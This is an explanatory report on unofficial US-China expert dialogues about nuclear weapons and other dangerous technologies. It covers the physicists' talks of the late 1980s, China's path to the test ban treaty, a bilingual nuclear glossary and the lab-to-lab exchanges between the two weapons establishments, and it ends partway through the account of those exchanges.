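# Unofficial expert and company dialogues with China on dangerous technologies, and the agreements they left behind

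## What are unofficial dialogues with China, and what counts as a lasting agreement?

Unofficial dialogues are meetings at which scientists, scholars, retired officials or company staff from different countries discuss problems that governments normally handle. The participants have no power to commit a government. People outside government have held such meetings with Chinese counterparts since the 1970s, on nuclear weapons, pathogens, hacking and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the meetings are between Americans and Chinese, and most are held in private.

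Unofficial dialogues exist alongside official relations that have often broken down. Washington suspended military contacts with China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and resumed them only in 1994. Since then, one side or the other has repeatedly cut them off to show displeasure, according to *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler, 2014), a study for the US Defense Department. The two countries have never had an arms control relationship, so experts have done most of the talking about nuclear weapons, according to *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022). Santoro heads the Pacific Forum, a policy institute that has organised many of these talks.

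Such meetings multiplied in the Asia-Pacific after the Cold War. Wheeler cites research that found almost no unofficial dialogues on regional security at the start of the 1990s, and a survey that counted 269 on all subjects in 2008, the survey's last year. A typical series meets once a year for two or three days, with formal sessions, smaller groups and shared meals. Each meeting usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, according to Ruhl's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. Ruhl wrote the report for Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises donors and has funded several dialogues with China.

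### The three tracks

The terms "Track 1" and "Track 2" go back to 1981, when the American diplomat Joseph Montville wrote about "Track 2" diplomacy with William Davidson. Montville worked on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and wanted a way around the deadlocked official process. Official diplomacy became known as Track 1.

Track 1 means official talks between governments, public or secret. In September 2026, for example, China and the US held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

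Track 2 means talks between people outside government, such as scholars, scientists and retired officials. One example is a three-day, off-the-record meeting on Indo-Pacific security in Guizhou province in October 2025. *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*, from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, describes the meeting.

In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials or officers join outside experts, nominally in a private capacity. The Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, held a dialogue under that name in Beijing on 25 August 2026 with about 40 officials, scholars and business people, according to Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*.

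Wheeler knows of no firm rule for telling Track 1.5 from Track 2, and organisers sometimes keep the label Track 2 when a few officials attend. The participants' professions do not settle the matter either. Wheeler counts the 1990s exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories as Track 1, although scientists did much of the talking. Ruhl finds the term Track 1.5 of little use for China, because Chinese participants come only with the Communist Party's permission and both delegations usually brief their governments afterwards. This objection has force, but an outsider can often establish whether serving officials attended, while usually having to guess how close a particular professor is to a ministry.

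### From a private conversation to policy

Organisers generally want information. China publishes less about its nuclear forces than the United States does, and Americans attend to hear how Chinese specialists reason. The Chinese hear Americans explain strategy documents that, in Santoro's view, foreign readers often misinterpret. Wheeler, who examined what the Pentagon could learn this way, concluded that it could gradually learn a modest amount over many meetings, but nothing that China wants to conceal.

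Another aim is to agree on a common vocabulary. Santoro recalls that Chinese experts avoided the word "deterrence" because it suggested blackmail to them, so they would not agree that China's new weapons were meant to strengthen deterrence. The two delegations' disagreement was partly about words. In 2008, the Committee on International Security and Arms Control of the US National Academies (the National Academies' committee) and its Chinese partner published a glossary of nuclear security terms in both languages.

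Unofficial talks also let a government test an idea without officially proposing it. Officials may ask a participant to present a proposal as a personal idea, so that no government is rebuffed if the other delegation reacts badly. One of Ruhl's interviewees called these "trial balloons". Many organisers also hope to lead the way to official talks by working on a subject until governments are ready to take it over. Santoro sees almost no point in reviving the nuclear dialogues without that goal. Wheeler places more value on contact itself, which can continue when official talks stop.

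For a private conversation to end in an agreement that works, four things have to happen in turn:

1. Participants report home.
2. Officials take up an idea from the report.
3. Governments negotiate over it.
4. Institutions carry out what the governments have agreed.

The first step is the easiest to observe. In July 2025 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and a Harvard University project held a Track 2 meeting with the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. The American delegation then met embassy staff in Beijing and briefed two State Department offices after returning home, according to *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach 2026). Chinese participants do the same. One Chinese scholar told an American analyst that a report follows every meeting with an American expert, according to the Hoover Institution's *Think Tanks*, which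 draws on 2018 interviews with seventeen analysts at eleven American think tanks.

Ideas often get lost after that. American participants complained to Wheeler of weak follow-up, both from one round to the next and in turning even modest ideas into government action. The American side is partly at fault too. *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020), a review of one long series of nuclear talks by people who took part, found that American policy had not adapted to what the American experts learned there.

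Unofficial talks can convey a warning faster than a proposal, because a warning may need only a reply rather than a negotiation. An unnamed former American policymaker told Ruhl that in 2020 Chinese officials used unofficial talks to signal their fear of an American attack in the South China Sea. The signal reached the Pentagon's leaders, who called their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming. The former policymaker is the only source for the role of unofficial talks in this episode.

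### What "private" means in China

Some American participants also have ties to their own government. The Pentagon has paid for some of these talks, and many American experts move in and out of office. But they can criticise official policy in public, and organisations that do so, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, run their own meetings with Chinese experts. Chinese partners have no comparable independence from the state. They are usually state academies, foundations led by retired officers, associations with government backing, or universities. Companies that take part answer to state regulators and sometimes to the state as owner. The following bodies are typical.

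| Chinese body | Tie to the state | Source |
|---|---|---|
| China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | Affiliated with the Foreign Ministry; a vice premier attended its opening in 2001 | Santoro; Wheeler |
| China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies | Founded by former officers; affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces | Wheeler; Santoro |
| Academy of Military Science | The army's largest research organisation; drafts speeches for senior commanders | Wheeler |
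| Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, partner of the National Academies' committee | Chairman in 2014 was a former head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs and maintains China's nuclear weapons | Wheeler |
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations | Linked to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service | Hoover Institution |
| China Institute of International Studies | Affiliated with the Foreign Ministry | Hoover Institution |
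| Center for China and Globalization | Professes independence, but must register with a government body | Hoover Institution |

The state also has a say in who meets whom. The analysts in the Hoover Institution survey reported that Chinese institutions needed central approval of topics and foreign guests before hosting a meeting, and that new rules generally limited scholars to one foreign trip a year. Chinese participants have told Americans that they hold coordination sessions beforehand. Wheeler concedes that Americans do not know how far the party directs what these participants say.

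This closeness gives foreigners a direct way to reach decision-makers. A researcher at a ministry's own institute already writes for the ministry, while an American professor has to find an official willing to listen. Chinese hosts can also introduce visitors to officials. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, recalls in *Taking Stock* that the organisers of the nuclear talks in Beijing arranged meetings for the Americans with senior generals and a vice foreign minister. Each delegation expects the other to include intelligence officers, who can pass on messages too. An American who took part in talks on AI and biology told a reporter that their presence was fine, because a report through intelligence channels would deliver the message faster.

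Access does not guarantee that the government will listen, however. Roberts writes that by 2018, Chinese experts were advising that official nuclear talks would be worthwhile, but Beijing was not listening.

The direct line reduces candour, because people whose superiors will read about the meeting have good reason to keep to official positions. Several of the analysts in the Hoover Institution survey said the problem had grown worse under Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012. One had moved away from Track 2 because even private conversations offered nothing beyond what the analyst called the "Xi Catechism". These are the impressions of one side in a year when relations were worsening fast, and others have found more candour. Wheeler, writing four years earlier, noted that Chinese delegates sometimes disagreed with one another in front of the Americans, though nobody could tell whether their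 disagreements matched the debate inside the government. Ruhl's interviewees found that Chinese participants who read out prepared statements in the formal sessions were more likely to speak freely outside them.

### Five levels of outcome, and the test of "lasting"

Dialogues produce very different results, so comparing them requires a common scale. The five levels below and the test for whether an agreement is lasting were created for this report and have no standing in law or in the research literature.

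1. Shared understanding: each side can state the other's position and the reasons for it, even where it disagrees.
2. A joint text: both sides accept the same wording, as in the nuclear glossary of 2008.
3. A changed practice or new institution: people or organisations start to do something differently. Chinese nuclear institutes, for instance, began to send young scientists abroad for training in arms control, as the Chinese physicist Li Bin recounts in a passage that Wheeler quotes.
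4. A political agreement between governments: leaders or ministries commit themselves without legal obligation. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi did so in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.
5. A binding treaty: states accept obligations under international law, as in the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

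The examples illustrate the levels, and unofficial talks may or may not have led to them. A higher level means a more formal commitment, but not necessarily a more useful one. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme while it was a party. A change in how a laboratory guards its material can improve safety more than a declaration by two presidents.

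A result counts as lasting if people still observe or use it after five years and it has survived at least one serious breakdown in relations. The second condition is needed because a result can last five years without being tested. Relations between the United States and China broke down in 1989 and again during the Taiwan missile crisis of 1995 and 1996. They broke down again in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in the same month that a US House committee published the Cox Report, which alleged Chinese theft of nuclear and missile secrets. Yao describes relations after 2017 as a "free fall". Results less than five years old are too recent to judge, so the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons cannot count as lasting before November 2029.

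The test applies to a dialogue's results, not to how long its meetings continue. The National Academies' committee has met its Chinese partner since 1988, which shows that both sides wanted to keep talking but not what they achieved. A glossary or a training programme may remain in use long after its creators have stopped meeting. Shared understanding is the hardest result to test, because it depends on what participants remember, and they retire or change jobs.

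### Why success is hard to judge

Most of the records are confidential. Meetings usually follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may not attribute what they heard to a named person. No office in the United States collects the results. Many specialists in these talks had never met before a Pentagon agency gathered them for a workshop in 2008. Most of what becomes public comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Santoro and Roberts both helped run talks that they assess, and Ruhl's employer pays for some. Their admissions of failure therefore deserve more weight than their praise. Roberts concedes, for example, that the nuclear series began without clearly defined objectives, which leaves little to measure it against.

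It is also hard to tell whether a dialogue led to the agreement that followed it. Governments that already want a deal are more likely to let their experts meet, so better relations can lead to both the dialogue and the agreement. Leaders may also get the same idea from their own staff, or give way to a threat unrelated to the dialogue. Ruhl gives little weight to statistical links between unofficial talks and good outcomes for reasons like these, and adds that self-promotion makes some claims of success hard to evaluate. Santoro calls the question of the nuclear dialogues' real impact "most certainly unanswerable".

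That is probably too gloomy as a general rule. Influence sometimes leaves traces, such as wording that appears in an unofficial draft before any official uses it, or a negotiator's later account of where a proposal came from. The claim that talks caused an agreement remains unproven if the only evidence is that they came first. Public records may also understate the talks' influence, because an official who picked up an idea from a closed meeting has little reason to say so.

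## Did scientists' talks help bring China into the nuclear test ban?

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, in March 1992. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. Two American physicists, Wolfgang Panofsky and Richard Garwin, believed their private talks with Chinese weapons scientists had contributed to these decisions. The talks helped create a group of Chinese arms control specialists, and at least one of them worked on the test ban negotiations. The evidence that the talks changed the government's mind is much weaker. Diplomatic pressure and a hurried series of Chinese nuclear tests explain the timing better.

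### How scientific contact resumed

China's Communist government cut most scientific ties with the West after 1949, but a few contacts survived. Zhou Peiyuan, a Chinese physicist with a doctorate from Caltech, attended several Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons and other policy questions. According to *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019), a history based partly on Panofsky's diaries, he met Jerome Wiesner there, who later became President Kennedy's science adviser. Beijing hoped that conversations at international conferences might ease tensions with Washington, according to Millwood's *An "Exceedingly Delicate Undertaking"*.

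In 1966 the US National Academy of Sciences and two scholarly councils set up a committee for scholarly communication with China. At first its members avoided politics. They encouraged American scientists to write to any Chinese researcher who cited their work, and to praise Chinese achievements such as the synthesis of insulin in 1965. But Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution, which was hostile to intellectuals and to the United States, began the same year as the committee. By 1971 the committee had cut its staff's hours by three quarters.

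That spring China gave visas to two American scientists associated with the Federation of American Scientists, a group that Chinese state media had praised for criticizing US policy. The committee decided it needed political help and appealed to the State Department and to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, who worried that Beijing was inviting mainly left-wing Americans. Millwood found that Kissinger made security protection and Rockefeller funding for the first Chinese scientific delegation conditional on the committee co-hosting it. Beijing agreed.

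The delegation arrived in November 1972, and over the next five years about five delegations a year travelled in each direction, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Hecker is a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, visited China in the summer of 1978, and the number of exchanges tripled that year. The two countries established diplomatic relations in January 1979, which Millwood credits to scientists as well as officials.

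Chinese hosts wanted to hear about advanced technology. The Chinese Electronics Society invited Garwin in 1974, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences invited Panofsky from 1976. The two men lectured on computers and particle physics and also raised arms control during their visits, but a regular dialogue on nuclear weapons did not begin until 1988.

### Panofsky's meetings in Beijing

By then Panofsky chaired the National Academies' committee, which had been holding private talks with Soviet scientists. He also advised the Chinese government on building a particle collider in Beijing, a post he got through his friend T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate. When the Americans first proposed arms control talks, the Chinese Academy of Sciences replied that it was the wrong partner because it was a civilian body, so Panofsky needed to reach the weapons designers instead.

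Panofsky met the Chinese participants on 23 May 1988. About thirty people attended, and his only American companion was a student who took notes. The Chinese participants included Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb; Cheng Kaijia, who had been a chief architect of its nuclear tests; and Hu Side, who later headed the China Academy of Engineering Physics. Panofsky had seen the guest list five days earlier and called it "somewhat frightening" in his diary.

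The Chinese first asked who paid for the National Academies' committee, and Panofsky answered that the money came from private foundations and accumulated funds. When asked whether the committee influenced government decisions, he said he could not be certain. One participant pointed out that China had no comparable organisation.

Panofsky then said in a talk that deep American and Soviet arms cuts would eventually involve China. In the discussion, a Chinese participant said that China would prefer a quota of tests for each nuclear power to a complete ban, because it needed tests to check that its weapons were reliable. Panofsky also argued against reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. He thought the economic case for it was so weak that any country that wanted it deserved suspicion. The physicist He Zuoxiu disagreed, and later said that Panofsky opposed reprocessing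 partly to protect the market for American fuel.

Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's nuclear weapons programme, had stayed away, though the future of the talks depended on him. Lee arranged for Panofsky to have lunch with Zhu the next day. In 1963 Zhu had written a report for China's premier calling that year's partial test ban "a big scam". At the lunch he mentioned some "political sensitivity" but promised to do his best. Hu recalled decades later that Zhu had to get permission from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

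The first formal meeting followed on 7 and 8 October 1988, with six Chinese participants. The American delegation included Garwin, who had helped turn the hydrogen bomb into a usable weapon, and Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. Both delegations kept their governments informed. The Americans had met State Department officials before leaving. Hu and his colleagues reported to Zhu every night, and Zhu suggested questions to ask and opinions to express.

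May opened with a paper on weapons in space, and two Chinese scientists replied with papers. Hu then explained why a ban on tests above ten kilotons would achieve little. The main problem for a designer is the primary, the smaller explosive that sets off a hydrogen bomb, and its yield is usually below ten kilotons. Even a one-kiloton limit would leave room for experiments. Hu thought a complete ban was unlikely in the near future and wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their testing to one, two or three explosions a year. May found the Chinese proposals fairly idealistic. The Americans mostly replied by describing what current policy would allow, and the Chinese were not prepared to discuss numbers.

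The Tiananmen killings of 1989 interrupted the series, which resumed in October 1991 in Irvine, California. That year the Chinese side formally set up the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, chaired by Zhu, who led the delegation to Irvine on his first visit to the United States since 1950. He told the Americans that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons, and that all nuclear powers should gradually pledge not to use them first. Wang calls this a remarkable statement from a man who had spent his career building the bomb. But no first use had been China's official policy for decades, so Zhu's statement is poor evidence that the Americans had changed his mind.

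### A new profession in the weapons institutes

The meetings had a clearer effect on staffing. In September 1990, probably in preparation for the Irvine meeting, Zhu called a meeting at China's defence science commission to increase the number of people working on arms control. He also helped make "arms control physics" a branch of applied physics, with its own students.

Li (2011) writes in *Promoting Effective China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dialogue* that the weapons institutes started sending scientists to international meetings in the late 1980s. At first the scientists joined only technical discussions, such as how to verify arms reductions or what effects a nuclear war would have, where they could use graphs and formulas. As they grew more confident, they moved on to policy. The institutes also sent younger scientists to train at Princeton, MIT, Stanford, the University of Maryland, the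 Union of Concerned Scientists and Sandia National Laboratories. By 2011 these younger scientists were in mid-career, and most of them played important roles in China's nuclear talks with other countries.

ISODARCO, an Italy-based group that runs courses on disarmament, also held arms control seminars in Beijing with Chinese partners. Li credits scientists from Italy and the United States, among others, with helping the Chinese institutes organise their own international meetings and apply for money from foreign foundations. According to Wang, however, Zhu declined to seek such money for arms control research.

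To support his argument, Li compares the weapons institutes with the Second Artillery, as China's missile force was then called. The missile force did equally secret work and faced similar foreign pressure to talk, but it was much more reluctant. Li concludes that expertise made the difference. That may explain who was willing to attend meetings, but the weapons scientists also had a motive that the missile officers lacked. In 1986 China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, had overruled the weapons programme and ended nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Zhu and his colleagues realised that international politics could suddenly change their work, and they wanted to know what was coming because they expected Washington to push for a complete test ban next.

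This change in practice lasted. The trainees were still taking part in nuclear talks in 2011, twelve years after the Cox Report ended cooperation between American and Chinese weapons laboratories.

### Did the talks influence the two treaties?

China wanted to keep the right to carry out "peaceful nuclear explosions", which use nuclear devices for jobs such as excavation. In the dialogue, the Americans argued that both superpowers had tried this and failed. Panofsky believed that the discussion of costs and benefits probably helped persuade China to drop its objections and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. He Zuoxiu, who had defended such explosions, changed his mind, but he said this was because of radioactive pollution, not Panofsky's argument. Wang thinks the dialogue may have influenced Chinese policy but cannot establish this without access to Chinese archives.

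The chronology counts against Panofsky's account. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but that treaty does not require a recognised nuclear power to give up peaceful nuclear explosions. Gill and Medeiros report in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that China was still demanding a right to them in the test ban negotiations, which began in 1994. It dropped the demand only in the summer of 1996. Gill and Medeiros link China's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty to its wider effort to repair its reputation after Tiananmen.

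In 2014, Garwin listed the Chinese government's signing of the test ban among the dialogue's achievements. Li claims more modestly that exchanges at various levels proved important during the negotiations. Neither identifies a decision that a particular conversation changed.

The best evidence of a link is the career of Zou Yunhua, an army officer and Zhu's assistant on arms control. She attended both meetings in 1988 and later spent time at Panofsky's research centre at Stanford. In January 1994 she wrote in a Chinese journal that a complete test ban was "an inevitable development". She then served with the Chinese delegation in Geneva during the negotiations. She could have carried knowledge from the private talks to the official ones, but she did not necessarily learn from the Americans that a ban was coming, because Zhu's circle had predicted one before the dialogue began.

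A broader argument comes from Johnston, in *Social States*, which covers China's behaviour in international institutions from 1980 to 2000. Johnston argues that Chinese officials accepted more limits on their own country because they dealt more and more with foreign colleagues. He describes three ways in which this can happen:

- Mimicking: newcomers copy what others do because they are unsure how to behave.
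- Social influence: people act to win approval or avoid criticism, without necessarily changing their views.
- Persuasion: people come to believe something new.

The test ban is one of his cases, but he mainly studied diplomats in official bodies such as the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, so his findings apply to private dialogues only by analogy. Social influence is also hard to tell apart from ordinary diplomatic pressure, since a government that signs a treaty to avoid embarrassment could be responding to either.

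China was under a lot of pressure to stop testing. The Soviet Union had stopped in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France resumed testing in 1995 but finished in January 1996, leaving China as the only country still testing when the treaty was nearly complete. Japan suspended its grant aid to China after a Chinese test in May 1995. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site, officially complained about possible environmental damage. When China announced a moratorium on 29 July 1996, it described the decision as partly a response to the appeals of countries without nuclear weapons.

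China also tested as much as it could before stopping. Gill and Medeiros count six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, more than twice China's average pace. The moratorium came hours after the last one. In 1986, Zhu and other scientists had persuaded the government to speed up testing, and they did so again after the United States moved towards a ban in 1992. They wanted to perfect a neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation, and to make warheads smaller.

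*The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (Zhang, 2025) examines the purpose of each Chinese nuclear test up to 1996, using accounts that Chinese weapons scientists and engineers have published since the 1990s. According to the Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026), these accounts describe a campaign that began in the late 1970s to produce a second generation of weapons. Zhang concludes that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than some analysts had thought. If so, China gave up less by accepting the treaty than it seemed to at the time.

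The debate inside the Chinese government is the strongest evidence against the claim that scientists' talks produced the signature. The weapons institutes and their military allies did not reject a test ban in principle, but they argued that China was not technically ready for one. The Foreign Ministry replied that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and that a ban would help stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The leadership sided with the ministry over the institutes, which had talked most with American scientists and were asking for more tests. Gill and Medeiros, who interviewed Chinese officials, add that the leadership justified its decision by national interest, not by a new belief in cooperative security.

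They also suspect that the leadership had decided in principle to sign by 1993 or earlier, because Chinese officials said from the start of the negotiations that they wanted a treaty by the end of 1996. If so, the socialisation of Chinese diplomats in Geneva would explain little of the decision. The earlier date would be more consistent with influence from the private dialogue, but equally consistent with influence from the campaign to restore China's reputation.

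In *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, Gallagher (2019) rejects the idea that Chinese experts "learned" to think about arms control as Americans do. She argues that progress came when Chinese leaders believed that other nuclear powers were moving towards China's ideas, such as broad pledges of restraint. If she is right, dialogue could still have helped by informing the Chinese about American intentions rather than by converting them.

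The talks probably made it easier for China to negotiate the test ban, because China had people who understood the technical questions. Nobody has shown that China would have refused to sign without the talks. They may even have helped China's weapons scientists judge how much time they had left for testing.

### Two glossaries

The 2008 nuclear glossary clearly came out of the scientists' talks, since the National Academies' committee and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control wrote it themselves. But its authority was limited even inside China. Scientists in the weapons institutes used *weishe* to translate "deterrence", but to the armed forces the same word meant "coercion". The glossary followed the scientists' usage, and according to Li, the Second Artillery had not fully accepted it three years after publication. He suggested that the Pentagon and the Chinese military write another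 glossary together. Even when scientists agreed on a translation, the officers in charge of the missiles might still understand an American message differently.

China later started a similar project among governments. Representatives of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) agreed on translations of nuclear terms and published a glossary in 2015. The 2008 glossary is an obvious precedent, though it may not have been the model. Gallagher expects the five-power glossary to be useful in practice but thinks it does not address the deeper disagreements. For example, Americans want to know how many weapons China has and where they are, while Chinese experts care more about whether the United States regards China as an enemy.

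### The dialogue and the test ban in late 2026

The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* lists the talks with China as "in progress" but gives no date for the latest meeting. The talks now have two parts, one with the nuclear weapons establishment on arms control, verification and delivery systems, and one with military institutes that work on cyber security.

Neither China nor the United States has ratified the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which cannot enter into force until both do. Neither country has announced a nuclear explosion since 1996. But Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny.

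The United States alleges that China set off a nuclear explosion in June 2020 with a force of ten tons of TNT, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb. Even that would break the treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. China's moratorium has lasted thirty years, through several breakdowns in relations, unless the charge is true, in which case China broke it after 24. Small tests are hard to detect, especially if a country "decouples" them by setting them off in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. The United States has blown up conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise such tests, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026).

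American officials are now attacking the treaty itself. In October 2026 the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The US government has still been discussing the 2020 allegation quietly with China. In May 2026 it joined Britain and France in proposing that the five recognised nuclear powers discuss better ways to monitor testing. CNN reported in October that the US government had considered reciprocal visits to test sites, and that China had proposed reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making that proposal.

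China's arsenal is growing fast. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, calls Chinese nuclear restraint a "myth" that hides the dangers of this expansion. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. China and the United States last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to meet again because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

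## What did the exchanges between nuclear laboratories achieve, and why did they stop?

From 1995, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) worked with the China Academy of Engineering Physics on arms control and nuclear material security. This lab-to-lab programme led to one large demonstration in Beijing. The programme collapsed early in 1999, after a House committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and nobody has managed to restart it. Cooperation with China's civilian institutes survived and probably made Chinese nuclear material safer. China obtained American weapons secrets by espionage, but the evidence that they leaked through the programme is weak.

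People who ran the exchanges wrote most of the record. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, gives the longest account. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), written by the manager of Sandia's projects with China, described the programme while it was still running. After the programme collapsed, Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist, defended it in a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critique published by Stanford University.

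Prindle calls the programme unofficial because no government officials took part. But the American scientists worked for government laboratories and needed government approval for every topic, so the programme was much closer to Track 1 than Panofsky's talks were.

### Yang Fujia and the visits to Lop Nur

The two weapons establishments first made contact through an old friendship. Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, had worked in Copenhagen in 1964 alongside Ray Nix, an American who later joined Los Alamos. In July 1978 Yang visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation and gave a talk on the X-ray analysis of a 2,500-year-old sword. Few people, even in China, knew how close he was to the weapons programme. One of its founders had tried to recruit him in 1960, and he took part in a nuclear test in 1984. According to Hecker, outsiders understood these ties only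 after an obituary appeared in 2022.

In January 1979 Harold Agnew, then the director of Los Alamos, sat at a banquet in Washington with a Chinese physicist he knew as K. C. Wang. This was Wang Ganchang, who had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. Agnew mentioned that he was interested in "defense science", and Yang then invited him to China. Agnew, who had left Los Alamos to run the company General Atomics, lectured at Fudan in 1980. He agreed to return only if he could see Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site. Yang arranged the trip, which Hecker dates to 1982, and Agnew became the first Westerner to visit the site.

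Agnew walked through the test tunnels and took home pieces of rock that the Chinese had drilled out. Los Alamos wanted them because foreigners estimate an explosion's size from how strongly it shakes the ground, which depends partly on the type of rock. His hosts asked many questions about American weapons, and he recalled telling them very little. They also asked for help with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone without a code from setting off a weapon. The US Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, refused because it said the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. Agnew thought the refusal was short-sighted.

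Other visits followed in both directions. In June 1988 Yang brought five of the academy's scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, the hydrogen bomb designer, who had met Panofsky in Beijing weeks earlier. In June 1990 John Hopkins, who led the Los Alamos weapons programme, visited Lop Nur and several weapons institutes with four companions. Three of the five visitors were associated with American intelligence analysis, and Hecker believes the Chinese knew this when they let them in.

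Both countries used the exchanges to collect information. Di Capua writes that the Americans' only specific purpose in the contacts of the 1980s was to learn about a programme they knew little about. The Chinese wanted to learn how American science worked. In 1981 a Chinese vice premier asked the Los Alamos physicist Louis Rosen how China could catch up, and Rosen advised him to send hundreds of young scientists abroad for at least a year each. When the vice premier asked whether Los Alamos would take them, Rosen persuaded Washington to agree, and Chinese researchers came to work on basic physics at the laboratory's particle accelerator.

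In 1984 American laboratories also began training Chinese specialists to account for nuclear material. By July 1994 five of them had completed long stays in the United States. Hecker credits this group with founding China's safeguards system, which they first applied to the country's two nuclear power plants. This change in practice came before the lab-to-lab programme began.

### "No mixing"

In February 1994 Yang accompanied a delegation to all three American laboratories. It included Hu Side, who would soon head the academy, and General Qian Shaojun of the defence science commission, the military body above the academy. The delegation asked to see the Nevada test site in return for Hopkins's visit to Lop Nur, but the Department of Energy refused.

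Hecker made his first trip to China the following month. The collapse of the Soviet Union had left large amounts of bomb material poorly guarded, and American laboratories were already helping Russian institutes secure it. Hecker wanted to know whether China had a similar problem. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, the research arm of the state nuclear company, he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent".

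In May 1994, as Hecker prepared to return, Yang advised him by fax that he could deal directly with Hu and the academy if he came as a scientist, but had to go through the defence science commission if he came as an official. There was to be "no mixing" of the two. Hecker later learned that the distinction mattered because the academy's director could approve foreign visits and scientific collaboration himself, but needed permission from higher up as soon as foreign officials were involved.

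That same month Hecker and his colleagues wrote a paper for Charles Curtis, the new under secretary of energy. They had concluded that Chinese designers cared most about reliability and relied on careful handling for safety. Chinese warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", which ensures that a weapon produces no significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. They also apparently lacked the less sensitive explosives that make such an accident unlikely. The Americans therefore had a reason to talk about weapons safety as well as guards and locks.

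In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited the academy's headquarters in Mianyang, in Sichuan province. They found primitive facilities and scientists who would discuss even the Tiananmen protests. But their hosts were not completely open. China carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur on 7 October, the week of the visit, and Hecker did not know about it at the time. Relying on Zhang's history of the Chinese tests, Hecker says the test demonstrated the key principles of a new generation of warheads.

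The academy gave Hecker a list of eight subjects for cooperation. Safeguards for nuclear material were on it, but so were shock waves, computational physics and laser fusion, which all help a weapons laboratory understand its warheads without testing them. Hecker recommended four areas to Curtis: basic research, conversion of defence work to civilian use, nonproliferation and nuclear weapons safety.

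Washington approved far less. The State Department limited the work to arms control and nonproliferation, which in practice meant nuclear material security, export controls and ways of verifying treaties. A committee from the State, Energy and Defense departments, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and two White House offices approved each topic. Many officials worried about espionage and about possible Chinese links to nuclear and missile programmes in Pakistan and North Korea.

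Hecker found the bureaucracy "stifling" and complained that Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons designers. Yang's advice suggests one reason, since a programme under six American agencies could hardly count as contact between scientists only. But Di Capua later relied on the controls for his best defence of the programme.

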